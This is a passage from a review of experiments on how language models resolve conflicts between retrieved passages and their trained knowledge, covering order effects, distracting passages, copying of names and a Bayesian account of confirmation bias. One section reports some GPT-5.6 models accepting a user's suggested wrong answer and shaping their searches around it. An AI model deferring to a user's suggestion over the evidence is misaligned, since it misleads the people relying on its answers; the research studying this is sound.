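Llama2-7B generally favoured whichever passage came last. Testing it only with the opposing passage first would have made it look extremely unlikely to change its answer, and testing only the other order would have suggested the opposite. The order effect depended on the questions, though. On StrategyQA, the model's ratio was 84.0% with the supporting passage first and 86.2% with the opposing passage first. In GPT-4, order made almost no difference, but it did matter whether a passage agreed with the model's own answer.

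Xie and colleagues also added irrelevant passages, which a search program ranked as close to the question but which were off its subject. Given only one such passage, ChatGPT replied "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, gave an answer drawn from the passage 18.2% of the time and gave its parametric answer only 9.8% of the time. Llama2-7B took its answer from the irrelevant passage in 92.4% of cases. Both models had answered these questions consistently before, so the irrelevant text displaced their parametric answers.

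Irrelevant passages misled the models less often when relevant passages were also present. With one supporting, one opposing and three irrelevant passages, ChatGPT gave an irrelevant answer 1.3% of the time and Llama2-7B 13.1%. Xie and colleagues did not select irrelevant passages that mention the parametric answer, so this experiment can't show whether such a mention helps the model keep that answer. Kortukov and colleagues call this pattern parametric bias.

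### Similarity, completeness and repetition

A model might also favour a passage because of how it is written. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models two passages for each question, one written by a language model and one retrieved from Wikipedia. Only one of the two led to the correct answer. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama2 models mostly followed the generated passage, whether it was right or wrong. When the retrieved passage was the correct one, they answered correctly at most 22% of the time, although each had answered correctly when given that passage alone.

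Agreement with parametric knowledge was probably not the main reason for the lead of generated text, although it was an obvious explanation because a model's writing tends to reflect what it learned. To test it, the researchers kept only questions for which the model's answer without documents (its closed-book answer), the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer all differed. On the questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 12.9% and its closed-book answer 0.9%. The lead of the generated text, measured as the difference between the first two shares divided by their sum, was 0.68, compared with 0.66 before the selection. It should have shrunk if agreement had been the main cause.

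Two other properties of the text fit the results better. Generated passages resembled the question more closely, and models preferred them more strongly when this difference was larger. This is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

Retrieval systems usually cut articles into blocks of fixed length, which can leave an argument unfinished. To test whether completeness matters, the researchers had models write longer passages, then cut these at the end of a sentence to about the same length as the retrieved ones. With these cut passages, the generated text's lead on Natural Questions fell from 0.75 to 0.49 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 in Llama2-13B, although the passages' similarity to the question barely changed. On TriviaQA, another question set, GPT-3.5's lead fell only from 0.64 to 0.58.

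These results don't directly explain the preference that Xie and colleagues found, since language models wrote both of their main passages. But in GPT-4's test, GPT-4 wrote the supporting passages and ChatGPT wrote the opposing ones. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, models usually preferred their own text to that of other models. Llama2-13B's lead on the selected questions was 0.58 for its own passages and 0.40 for GPT-3.5's, although neither set of passages agreed with its closed-book answer. A preference for its own style could account for part of GPT-4's result. In ChatGPT's test, ChatGPT wrote the passages on both sides and showed no preference for the supporting one. This is only suggestive, because Vicuna-7B also fell below half even though ChatGPT wrote its opposing passages.

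Besides agreement with a model's initial answer, repetition can affect whether the model changes that answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from the web. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and a Gemini 2.5 model received up to ten passages that opposed their initial answers. Ten paraphrases of one passage changed 69.8 to 76.5% of answers, depending on the model, while ten different passages changed 62.9 to 67.6%, even though they contained more information. With only one or two passages, however, different passages changed more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers than paraphrases did.

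Naphade also started some prompts with one passage that agreed with the model's answer and one that disagreed. The models then changed their answers less often, and further paraphrases had much less effect on Llama-3.1-70B. Placing the agreeing passage first made that model 3.5% more likely to keep its answer. This effect is small and runs in the opposite direction to the one in Llama2-7B.

Web searches often return several pages that copy the same claim. If that claim matches what a model learned in training, the model could favour it only because it is repeated, yet appear biased towards its own beliefs. Popular claims are probably common in both search results and training data, so experiments with unsorted search results would confuse the effect of repetition with the effect of the model's beliefs.

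### Well-known facts

Xie and colleagues found that models kept their original answers more often when the question was about a popular subject, as measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, its memorization ratio reached about 80% for the most popular questions.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that this kind of certainty matters only in some situations, and that studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different ones:

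- If a model sees a single document and nothing brings up its own answer, the quality of the document decides whether it changes its mind.
- If its own answer and an opposing document are both in play, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact.
- If the instructions name the source to trust, the instructions decide.

Jeripity Venkata tested the account with 450 PopQA questions in three bands of popularity. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open models DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The opposing document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When it was the only document, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini accepted it in 98 to 99% of cases, and popularity made little difference.

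In another condition, the conversation already contained the model's own closed-book answer as its previous reply. GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence 84.0% of the time and Claude 85.1%. The question's popularity now mattered. GPT-5.5 accepted the sentence for 94.6% of the least popular questions and 71.0% of the most popular, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini's acceptance rate hardly changed, at 96.0%.

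This is the best evidence on how recent models treat text that agrees with them, but the matching text was only the model's earlier answer, not a supporting passage. The prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which the single-sentence prompt did not, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole difference. When a prompt only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model still accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time. A model may also treat its own reply in a conversation as a commitment, which it wouldn't do with a retrieved passage.

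The results for errors go against the hypothesis, since no model was significantly more likely to keep a wrong answer than a right one. When the prompt reported the model's earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the opposing sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference.

Popularity also has less influence in some models than in others. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Their main test used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. In 17 of the models, the learned answer was clearly more common for countries that people write about more. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. This may be because models trained on very large amounts of text learn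 even the rarer facts well. However, the study measured frequency in a general collection of texts, which may not match those models' training data.

Larger models relied on memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of learned answers, partly because the smallest models had never learned some of the facts. Naphade reports the same trend in ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On the fitted curve, the average shift that evidence causes in the probability of "yes" falls gently, from about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters to 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Naphade also reports a shift of only 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, but this probably understates how far the evidence moved individual answers. It is close to the change in the model's average probability of "yes", in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.

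### Instructions, wording and filler

Instructions can outweigh all of these influences. Jeripity Venkata told the same five models to use only the document, and they accepted its false sentence essentially every time. They followed the document less often when told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

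Longer and more credible passages may be harder to ignore. Sun and colleagues also told models to rely on their own knowledge, but gave them whole passages. GPT-5.2 chose the answer that matched its belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradicting passage was implausible. The length of the text may not be the only reason these results differ from Jeripity Venkata's, because the tests used different models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) and different formats. Still, GPT-5.2 showed no general tendency to cling to its beliefs in this test, since it often abandoned them despite being told to rely on its own knowledge.

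Even small changes of wording can affect how often a model gives its learned answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their question-and-answer prompt with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of", the share of learned answers from Qwen3-14B changed by 95 percentage points. Further training to make models follow instructions had no consistent effect. It raised the share by an average of 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

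They also tested filler, which might help the model's own answer by drawing attention away from the false statement. They placed a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this text raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, the opposite of what softmax crowding would suggest. The share fell in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral-3. When the filler was true statements about the capitals of other countries, the share fell in almost all the Pythia models. The effect of filler depends on its content and the model at least as much as on its length.

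These prompts all contained only a statement opposing the model's learned answer. They measure how strongly a model keeps to that answer when the context contradicts it, rather than which of two passages it prefers. The models were all open, with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Documents that agree with the model

If models handle matching text better, they should read more accurately when a document agrees with what they know. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave six models one passage at a time and told them to answer from it alone. All six scored higher when the passage agreed with their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points higher on agreeing passages than on implausible contradictory ones. Contradiction had little effect when the models only had to copy out the sentence that contained the answer. Evidently, they could find the relevant words in a contradictory passage but had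 difficulty turning them into an answer.

*MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real facts with fictitious versions. On questions whose answers appeared in the text and differed between the two versions, all nine models did worse with the fictitious documents, six of them significantly. A model can answer correctly from a factual document by reading it, remembering the fact or both, but with a fictitious document it can only rely on reading. The lower scores therefore don't prove that models gave the remembered answer instead. When a document lacked the evidence to answer, models may have been more willing to answer anyway if its content was factual, but the difference was not statistically significant.

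The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure how much models use documents that agree with them. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) broke 200 Wikipedia articles into single facts. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, up to 50 facts about a topic and asked them to describe the topic. With 30 or more facts, about 67% of the statements in the replies followed from the supplied text, and the rest were additions. With longer contexts, the models also used the first part more than the rest.

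Tao and colleagues attribute the supported statements to the context and the additions to parametric knowledge. But the models had probably seen these articles in training and could have produced some of the supported statements without the text. Researchers can't tell which source a model used when both contain the answer, so most rely on cases where the two conflict.

### Results on newer models

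Xie and colleagues ran their balanced experiment on models from 2023, and Naphade's strongest models are also well behind those now in use. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the most recent model in these comparisons of passages that support and oppose a learned belief. Researchers have tested newer models on related questions.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on labelling personal attributes from a text. Some texts bore the name of a public figure the models already knew about. All three models followed the evidence in the text over that knowledge, even when the text only implied the answer. Claude still made errors in 6% of these implicit cases, but its errors were not biased towards what it knew about the public figure. When the text contained too little evidence, Claude and Gemini consistently declined to give a label, while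 GPT-5.6 Luna often gave the one it remembered. These models therefore relied on memory, if at all, only when the text did not provide enough evidence. The experiment did not give them supporting and opposing passages together.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models had no answers of their own from training. When a model received all the evidence in full, placing a document for the wrong answer first had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. This suggests that newer models may no longer show the large order effects found in Llama2-7B and PaLM2. But three documents supported the right answer and only two supported the wrong one, so a model could succeed by following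 the majority, and an evenly balanced set would be a harder test.

In another experiment, the models had to search for evidence themselves, and the user suggested a wrong answer and asked them to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

In the two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, most of the damage from the user's suggestion occurred before they read anything that contradicted it. The share of cases in which Luna's searches found opposing evidence was 55.5 percentage points lower than when the user suggested nothing. The two models usually accepted an opposing document once they opened one. Luna still gave the suggested answer in 12% of such cases and Sol in none, while MiniMax M2.5 did so in 45%.

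The search program matched keywords, so a query that contained the suggested name brought up documents with that name. Xiao and Yu therefore can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from the effect of keyword matching. A belief from training could influence searches in the same way if the model puts its expected answer into the query. The retrieved documents would then mostly agree with that answer, and the model would keep a wrong belief even if it read them impartially.

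### From answers to attention

Counts of models' answers directly test whether models follow passages more often when those passages match their own answer. The counts support this for GPT-4 and, more weakly, for several other models, but style, repetition and order can produce effects of the same size.

These experiments don't measure attention. If a model keeps its answer in 65% of balanced cases, its attention heads might favour the supporting passage, or they might treat both passages equally while the feed-forward layers determine the answer in close cases. The order effect in Llama2-7B is ambiguous in the same way. The model may attend more to later text, or it may attend to both passages equally and let the later one overwrite what the earlier one contributed.

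## Behavioural experiments: irrelevant text that mentions the model's own answer

Retrieved passages often mention a model's answer without supporting it. An article about a company's new chief executive, for example, will probably name the old one, and a model trained before the change may still give the old name when asked who runs the company. In this section, "matching text" means any text that mentions the parametric answer, even if it is irrelevant to the question or contradicts that answer.

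Kortukov and colleagues estimated how common this is using FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Each question is linked to a web page that contains the current answer. The closed-book answers of four open models appeared on these pages for 23 to 34% of the questions, and 44 to 62% of those answers were wrong. So for roughly 10 to 20% of all questions, the page contained both the correct answer and the model's wrong one.

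### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

Kortukov and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got wrong closed-book, then gave it a real document containing the correct answer. Most earlier experiments had used invented passages to contradict correct answers. Kortukov and colleagues used six question sets (Natural Questions, SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA and HotpotQA) and three main models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B).

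To decide which answers were wrong, the researchers used a program trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A simple comparison of strings counts "3" as wrong if the expected answer is "three", so a model that repeats "3" after reading the document would appear to be keeping a wrong answer. A second program removed answers that the document did not contradict, such as ones that were merely too broad. This left between 1,185 and 7,007 questions for each combination of model and question set. When the researchers compared strings and skipped the filtering, Llama2-7B seemed to keep its wrong answer on 7.3% of Natural Questions, compared with 1.4% under the better method.

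They sorted the answers that the models gave after reading the document into three classes:

- **Correct update:** the model changed its answer to the correct one.
- **Retained answer:** the model repeated its wrong parametric answer.
- **Incorrect update:** the model changed its answer, but the new one was also wrong.

On average across the six question sets, Llama2-7B updated its answer correctly in 77.0% of cases, updated it incorrectly in 21.3% and kept it in 1.6%. Across the three models and six sets, the share of retained answers ranged from 0.1% to 6.2%. GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested separately, kept 12.0% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA but 3.5% on average.

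These models therefore rarely kept a wrong answer when a single good document corrected it, perhaps partly because they were not confident in that answer to begin with.

The large number of incorrect updates overstates how often the models were wrong. Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions by hand. They found that 42 were in the wrong format, 23 were in fact correct, and 13 gave a different, wrong item from the document. The class may also include a few retained answers, because an answer counted as retained only if it repeated the closed-book wording exactly.

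### Masking the name and adding it

When Llama2-7B kept its wrong parametric answer, the document contained that answer in 32 to 88% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 5 to 28% of cases overall. On Natural Questions, 615 of the roughly 6,900 documents contained the model's wrong answer. The published figures imply that the model kept its answer about 9% of the time with these documents and about 0.6% of the time with the rest.

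This difference is only a correlation. A document that mentions the wrong answer probably discusses several people or places of the right type, which makes it harder to read correctly whatever the model believed beforehand. Kortukov and colleagues therefore changed the documents in two experiments. In the first, they masked the wrong answer wherever it appeared by replacing its first token with a space. In the second, they added the wrong answer after the document, preceded by the words "Unrelated text". For instance, after a document listing the BBC stations that would broadcast a game, they added this label and "talkSPORT", the name of another radio station.

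The table gives the results for Llama2-7B. "Kept" is the percentage of cases in which the model repeated its wrong answer, and "correct" is the percentage in which it gave the right one.

| Question set | Kept: original | Kept: masked | Kept: added | Correct: original | Correct: masked | Correct: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 77.3 |
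| NewsQA | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 72.8 |

Masking lowered retention by at most 1.8 percentage points in the three main models (for Mixtral on SearchQA), but most documents contained no matching name to mask. If masking changed nothing in those documents, then in the documents that did mention the name, it lowered Llama2-7B's retention from about 9% to between 1 and 2% on Natural Questions, and from about 11% to 6% on TriviaQA.

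However, masking didn't make the model more accurate. The share of correct answers fell slightly in four of the six sets, stayed the same in one and rose by 0.3 points in the other. The model generally replaced its old wrong answer with a new one. This suggests that the matching name often determined which mistake the model made, rather than whether it made one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because deleting part of a name also damages the document and may have caused some errors.

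Adding the name lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on Natural Questions and 13.0 on SQuAD, a large effect for a name explicitly labelled as unrelated. This experiment is the most direct test of the hypothesis that irrelevant text causes errors when it matches a model's beliefs. The effect occurred in every model and question set. Retention rose by an average of 7.9 points in Llama2-7B and 4.8 in the larger Llama2-70B. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on the question sets reduced its average rise to 4.3 points.

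### Would another name have had the same effect?

The added name could have caused errors in three ways:

- **Distraction:** extra text makes the model less accurate, whichever wrong answer it then gives.
- **Copying:** any name in the prompt becomes a more likely answer, whether or not the model believed it before.
- **Preference for a match:** a name has more influence because it is the model's own answer.

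A model shows confirmation bias only if it favours text because the text matches its own answer. To test for this, the researchers would have needed to add a different wrong name of the same type, such as another radio station, and count how often the model gave that name instead. Neither their main experiments nor their appendices include this control. Masking has the same limitation, since deleting any name from a document probably makes the model less likely to give it.

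The results for GPT-3.5 suggest that the added line distracted the model. On Natural Questions, the line raised the share of retained answers by only 1.6 points, but accuracy fell by 8.9 points, so most of the new errors were not the model's old answer. The line may have confused the model or led it to answer in a form that the scoring program rejected.

The added name's position could also have increased the effect. The name came directly before the question, and in experiments by Xie and colleagues, Llama2-7B tended to follow whichever passage came last. Putting the name before the document would have tested this.

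### Contextual entrainment

There is good evidence that language models copy from their prompts. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to almost any token that has already appeared in the prompt, which they call contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple factual questions, each preceded by a short piece of text that did not answer it. For example, a question about the colour of a mango's flesh might follow a statement that bananas are white inside, a statement that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, or the random word "Promotion".

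In all three cases, the probability of the word from the context ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion") rose, often by a factor of 10 to 100. It usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a hundredfold rise rarely made the word the most likely answer. A random word is unrelated to the question and gives no evidence that it is the answer, so this part of the effect does not depend on the text matching the model's beliefs.

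Meaning did affect the size of the increase. Before asking which continent Greece is on, Niu and colleagues told the model either that Japan is in Asia or that Japan is in Africa. The false sentence raised the score of "Africa" more than the true one raised the score of "Asia". If models generally gave more weight to text that agreed with their knowledge, we would expect the opposite. However, the sentences were about Japan and the question was about Greece, so the experiment did not test whether a word gets an extra boost when it is the model's own answer to the question.

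Irrelevant text sometimes helped. Given the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the primary language of Russia is Russian, the model favoured "Spanish", because the added statement made clear that the sentence should end with the name of a language.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the distracting word, with a penalty for every head they turned off. For questions about capital cities, this procedure selected 36 heads. The researchers tested the result on facts that they had not used to choose the heads:

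| | Score of distracting word | Its average rank |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no context | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| All heads on, with context | 12.99 | 38 |
| 36 heads off, no context | 7.87 | 1,707 |
| 36 heads off, with context | 8.01 | 1,290 |

With the heads off, the context raised the distracting word's score by 0.14, compared with 4.24 when all heads were on. The model still recalled other facts, and its accuracy in arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about 3%.

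This is strong evidence that attention heads help cause copying, at least in this model and with short prompts. But the heads helped cause copying of words the model had no reason to believe were correct, so the result doesn't show that attention favours matching text. Switching off a head also removes everything it contributes, not just what it takes from the distracting word. The set of selected heads varied with the type of fact, from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products, so it would be misleading to call them a fixed copying unit. Niu and colleagues did not test retrieved documents or models with more than 13 billion parameters.

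### How copying can look like a preference

Copying could explain much of parametric bias even if the model gives every name the same boost. Suppose a mention adds an amount $\delta$ to the score of any name $a$, relative to the correct answer $b$. Because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, the odds become

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(a)}{P_{\text{after}}(b)} = e^{\delta} \times \frac{P_{\text{before}}(a)}{P_{\text{before}}(b)}$$

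Mentioning a name multiplies its odds by the same factor, whichever name it is. A mention may therefore move a close competitor ahead of the correct answer, but a name that started far behind stays behind.

In the capital-city experiment, the context reduced the correct answer's average lead over the distracting word from 10.76 to 7.69. This drop of 3.07 multiplies the distracting word's odds against the correct answer by about 22. In an invented example, a model has read a passage that names only Coldplay as the halftime performer. It gives "Coldplay" a probability of 0.90, "Beyoncé", its parametric answer, 0.06, and "Lady Gaga" 0.0006. If an irrelevant line then mentions Beyoncé and the odds of her name rise by a factor of 22, "Beyoncé" gets 0.58 and "Coldplay" 0.40, so the model gives its old wrong answer. If the line mentions Lady Gaga instead, the same increase raises her name to only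 0.013, and the model still answers "Coldplay".

A researcher who counted answers would find that mentioning the parametric answer had much more influence than mentioning the other name, although the model treated both mentions in the same way. The model's belief matters here only because it gives "Beyoncé" a head start. Confirmation bias would require a larger $\delta$ for the parametric answer than for other names. Changing an answer because of an irrelevant line would still be a mistake, but it would come from copying rather than a preference for agreement.

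Adding a different name, as described above, is therefore a necessary control but not a sufficient one. Researchers would also have to measure each name's probability before and after the text mentions it and compare the changes in log-odds, preferably using a second name that started out about as probable as the model's own answer. Neither Kortukov and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues made this comparison.

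It is also unclear whether uniform copying is strong enough to explain the whole rise from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions. That depends on how often the parametric answer was already almost as probable as the correct one, and Kortukov and colleagues did not report the probabilities. The factor of 22 comes from a different model and from much simpler prompts that did not contain the correct answer. The documents used by Kortukov and colleagues did contain it, so copying would have favoured it too.

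### Names in passages that deny them

If models copy names from the text, a name can influence the answer even when the text describes it as wrong. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, which film features the song "On the Road Again". One passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage called it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the model answered with that film. When the second passage discussed Willie Nelson's other songs instead, the model answered correctly.

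The model may already have believed the misconception, but there is no particular reason to think so, because another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, invented the passage. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the opposite direction. Changing one document in a set to deny the correct answer often left accuracy fairly high, at 54.74% on one question set. The paper attributes this to the altered document still naming the right person or thing, which the model may then give as its answer. The model could also have taken the answer from the other documents or from memory.

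### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues devised a measure of distraction that applies to any irrelevant passage. They give a model a question $q$ and a single passage $p$ that does not contain the answer, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage can't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

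They call a passage a hard distractor if this value is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. To test whether the measure predicts real mistakes, they gave seven models questions from Natural Questions with the correct passage, either alone or with one distractor. When there was a distractor, they averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of correct answers with the correct passage alone and the percentage points lost when a distractor was added.

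| Model | Correct passage only | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Weak distractors lowered it much less, so the drop came mostly from the content of the extra passage rather than its presence.

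Models also tended to agree on which passages were distracting, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.47 to 0.76. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that being distracting is largely a property of the passage. We might expect less agreement if distraction came mainly from a match with each model's own mistaken beliefs, but models train on much of the same text and probably share many mistakes, so the correlations don't rule this out. Individual passages sometimes affected models very differently. The one about *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

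The measure can't separate distraction from memory, because it also counts cases where a passage prompts the model to ignore the instruction and give its parametric answer. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that models may answer from memory, but argue that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so the ranking of the passages would still be valid. That argument fails if passages that mention the parametric answer make the model more likely to give it, which is what parametric bias means. Recording the answers as well as the refusals would show how often the model gives its parametric answer.

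### Search results contain many distractors

Hard distractors are common in ordinary search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) searched Wikipedia for answers to questions from three test sets and measured how much each irrelevant result distracted Qwen 2.5 7B (*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*). With a keyword search, 50.5% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results. The share was 62.8% with a search that compares meanings, and rose to 65.5% when a second program reordered the results by relevance.

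Better search found more relevant passages but also more distracting ones, which makes sense because a passage that a search program wrongly rates as relevant is likely to mislead the language model too. In a controlled test with five passages, replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered Qwen's accuracy by 5 to 8 points, depending on the passages' positions. Reordering real search results to put the best ones in the positions the model gives most weight made almost no difference, probably because this moved hard distractors into those positions along with the relevant passages.

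These losses are well below the "up to 30%" that Mohsin and colleagues give for a single irrelevant passage, citing two 2025 papers, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Amiraz and colleagues. The main experiments by Amiraz and colleagues don't support that figure. They found a loss of 6 to 11 points, which is only 7 to 15% even as a share of the original accuracy. The figure may come from Yang and colleagues, but it shouldn't be taken as the typical loss from one distracting passage beside a correct one.

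Neither Amiraz and colleagues nor Cuconasu and colleagues sorted the distractors by whether they mentioned the model's closed-book answer. Their results show that irrelevant passages cause errors, but not how many of these errors involve text that matches that answer.

### Irrelevant text can suppress a correct answer

Irrelevant text can also stop a model from using what it knows, which is the opposite of parametric bias. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) selected facts that each model could state correctly, then repeated the questions with one to four irrelevant documents. The documents covered the same kind of fact but did not contain the fact the model needed. For example, a question about someone's occupation came with documents about other people's occupations. The questions were multiple-choice,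 and one option was "unknown".

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose "unknown" on questions adapted from PopQA. The neutral instruction told the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge. A stronger one told it that the documents were insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge. The strongest told it to write down what it knew before answering.

| Model | Neutral | Use own knowledge | Write it down first |
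|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.4 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |

With the neutral instruction, most models declined to answer at least about half the questions, although they knew the answers. They could still give those answers when they had to state what they knew first. Irrelevant passages had a similar effect on ChatGPT in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, where it mostly replied "uncertain".

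Jeripity Venkata treats this suppression as a baseline that applies whenever a model receives context, and reports that models disregarded their trained answers in over 60% of cases across three domains. Cheng and colleagues give that figure only for scientific knowledge, which they tested with made-up species, and found that models recalled everyday knowledge much better. The low rate for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, also suggests that suppression is not inevitable.

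Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, in which models learn to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, but seldom from both. Results from Amiraz and colleagues are consistent with this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions accompanied by highly distracting passages, and half of the questions had no relevant passage. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA questions for which no passage contained the answer then rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. The training questions came from a different set, so the model had probably learned to use knowledge it already had.

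Suppression makes the effect of matching text harder to predict. When a model declines to answer, the irrelevant text has prevented a correct answer but has not produced a confident error. An irrelevant passage that mentions the model's answer might even make a correct answer more likely. Kortukov and colleagues could not observe this benefit because they studied only questions that the models had got wrong. Cheng and colleagues studied questions that the models had got right, but did not compare irrelevant documents that mentioned the answer with ones that did not.

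## Belief-updating studies: telling bias from reasonable trust in prior knowledge

A reader who sees one passage for an opinion and one against it can reasonably keep that opinion if it rested on good evidence and the two passages cancel each other out. Experiments with balanced passages therefore leave open whether models give too much weight to evidence that agrees with them or reasonably rely on prior knowledge. In this section, "matching text" means any evidence that supports the answer a model favours at the time, whether that answer comes from training or from earlier in the prompt.

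### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move a belief, and it is simplest in odds. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the only rival 20% has odds of 4 to 1. Each passage has a likelihood ratio, $LR$, which is how many times more probable the passage would be if the model's answer were true than if the rival were. For two passages that don't depend on each other,

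$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2$$

Suppose the supporting passage has a ratio of 3 and an equally strong opposing passage has a ratio of 1/3. The odds are then $4 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4$, so the model should still be 80% sure. If the model overweights the supporting passage by raising its ratio to the power 1.5, the odds become $4 \times 3^{1.5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 6.9$, or 87%, and only the extra 7 points are confirmation bias.

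Counting answers would miss this difference, because a model that always gives its most probable answer would give the same answer whether its probability was 80% or 87%. The bias changes the answer only in close cases. For example, if the opposing passage were stronger, with a ratio of 1/15, the unbiased model would fall to 44% and change its answer, while the biased model would stay at 58% and keep it.

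GPT-4 kept its answer in 65.4% of the balanced cases that Xie and colleagues constructed. This shows that it favored its prior belief, but not that it gave too much weight to the supporting passage. A ratio of 50% is the right benchmark only for a reader who has no prior opinion or has set it aside. The higher ratio for popular subjects could also reflect reasonable trust in prior knowledge, since a model probably has better grounds for its beliefs about them.

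The models' updating is harder to defend because the supporting passages in that experiment were their own background text. A passage that only restates what a model learned in training isn't new evidence, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. An ideal reader who recognised this would end up at 57% in the example rather than 80%. But the models weren't told where the passages came from, and they could reasonably have treated them as independent sources.

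### What a sound test would measure

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

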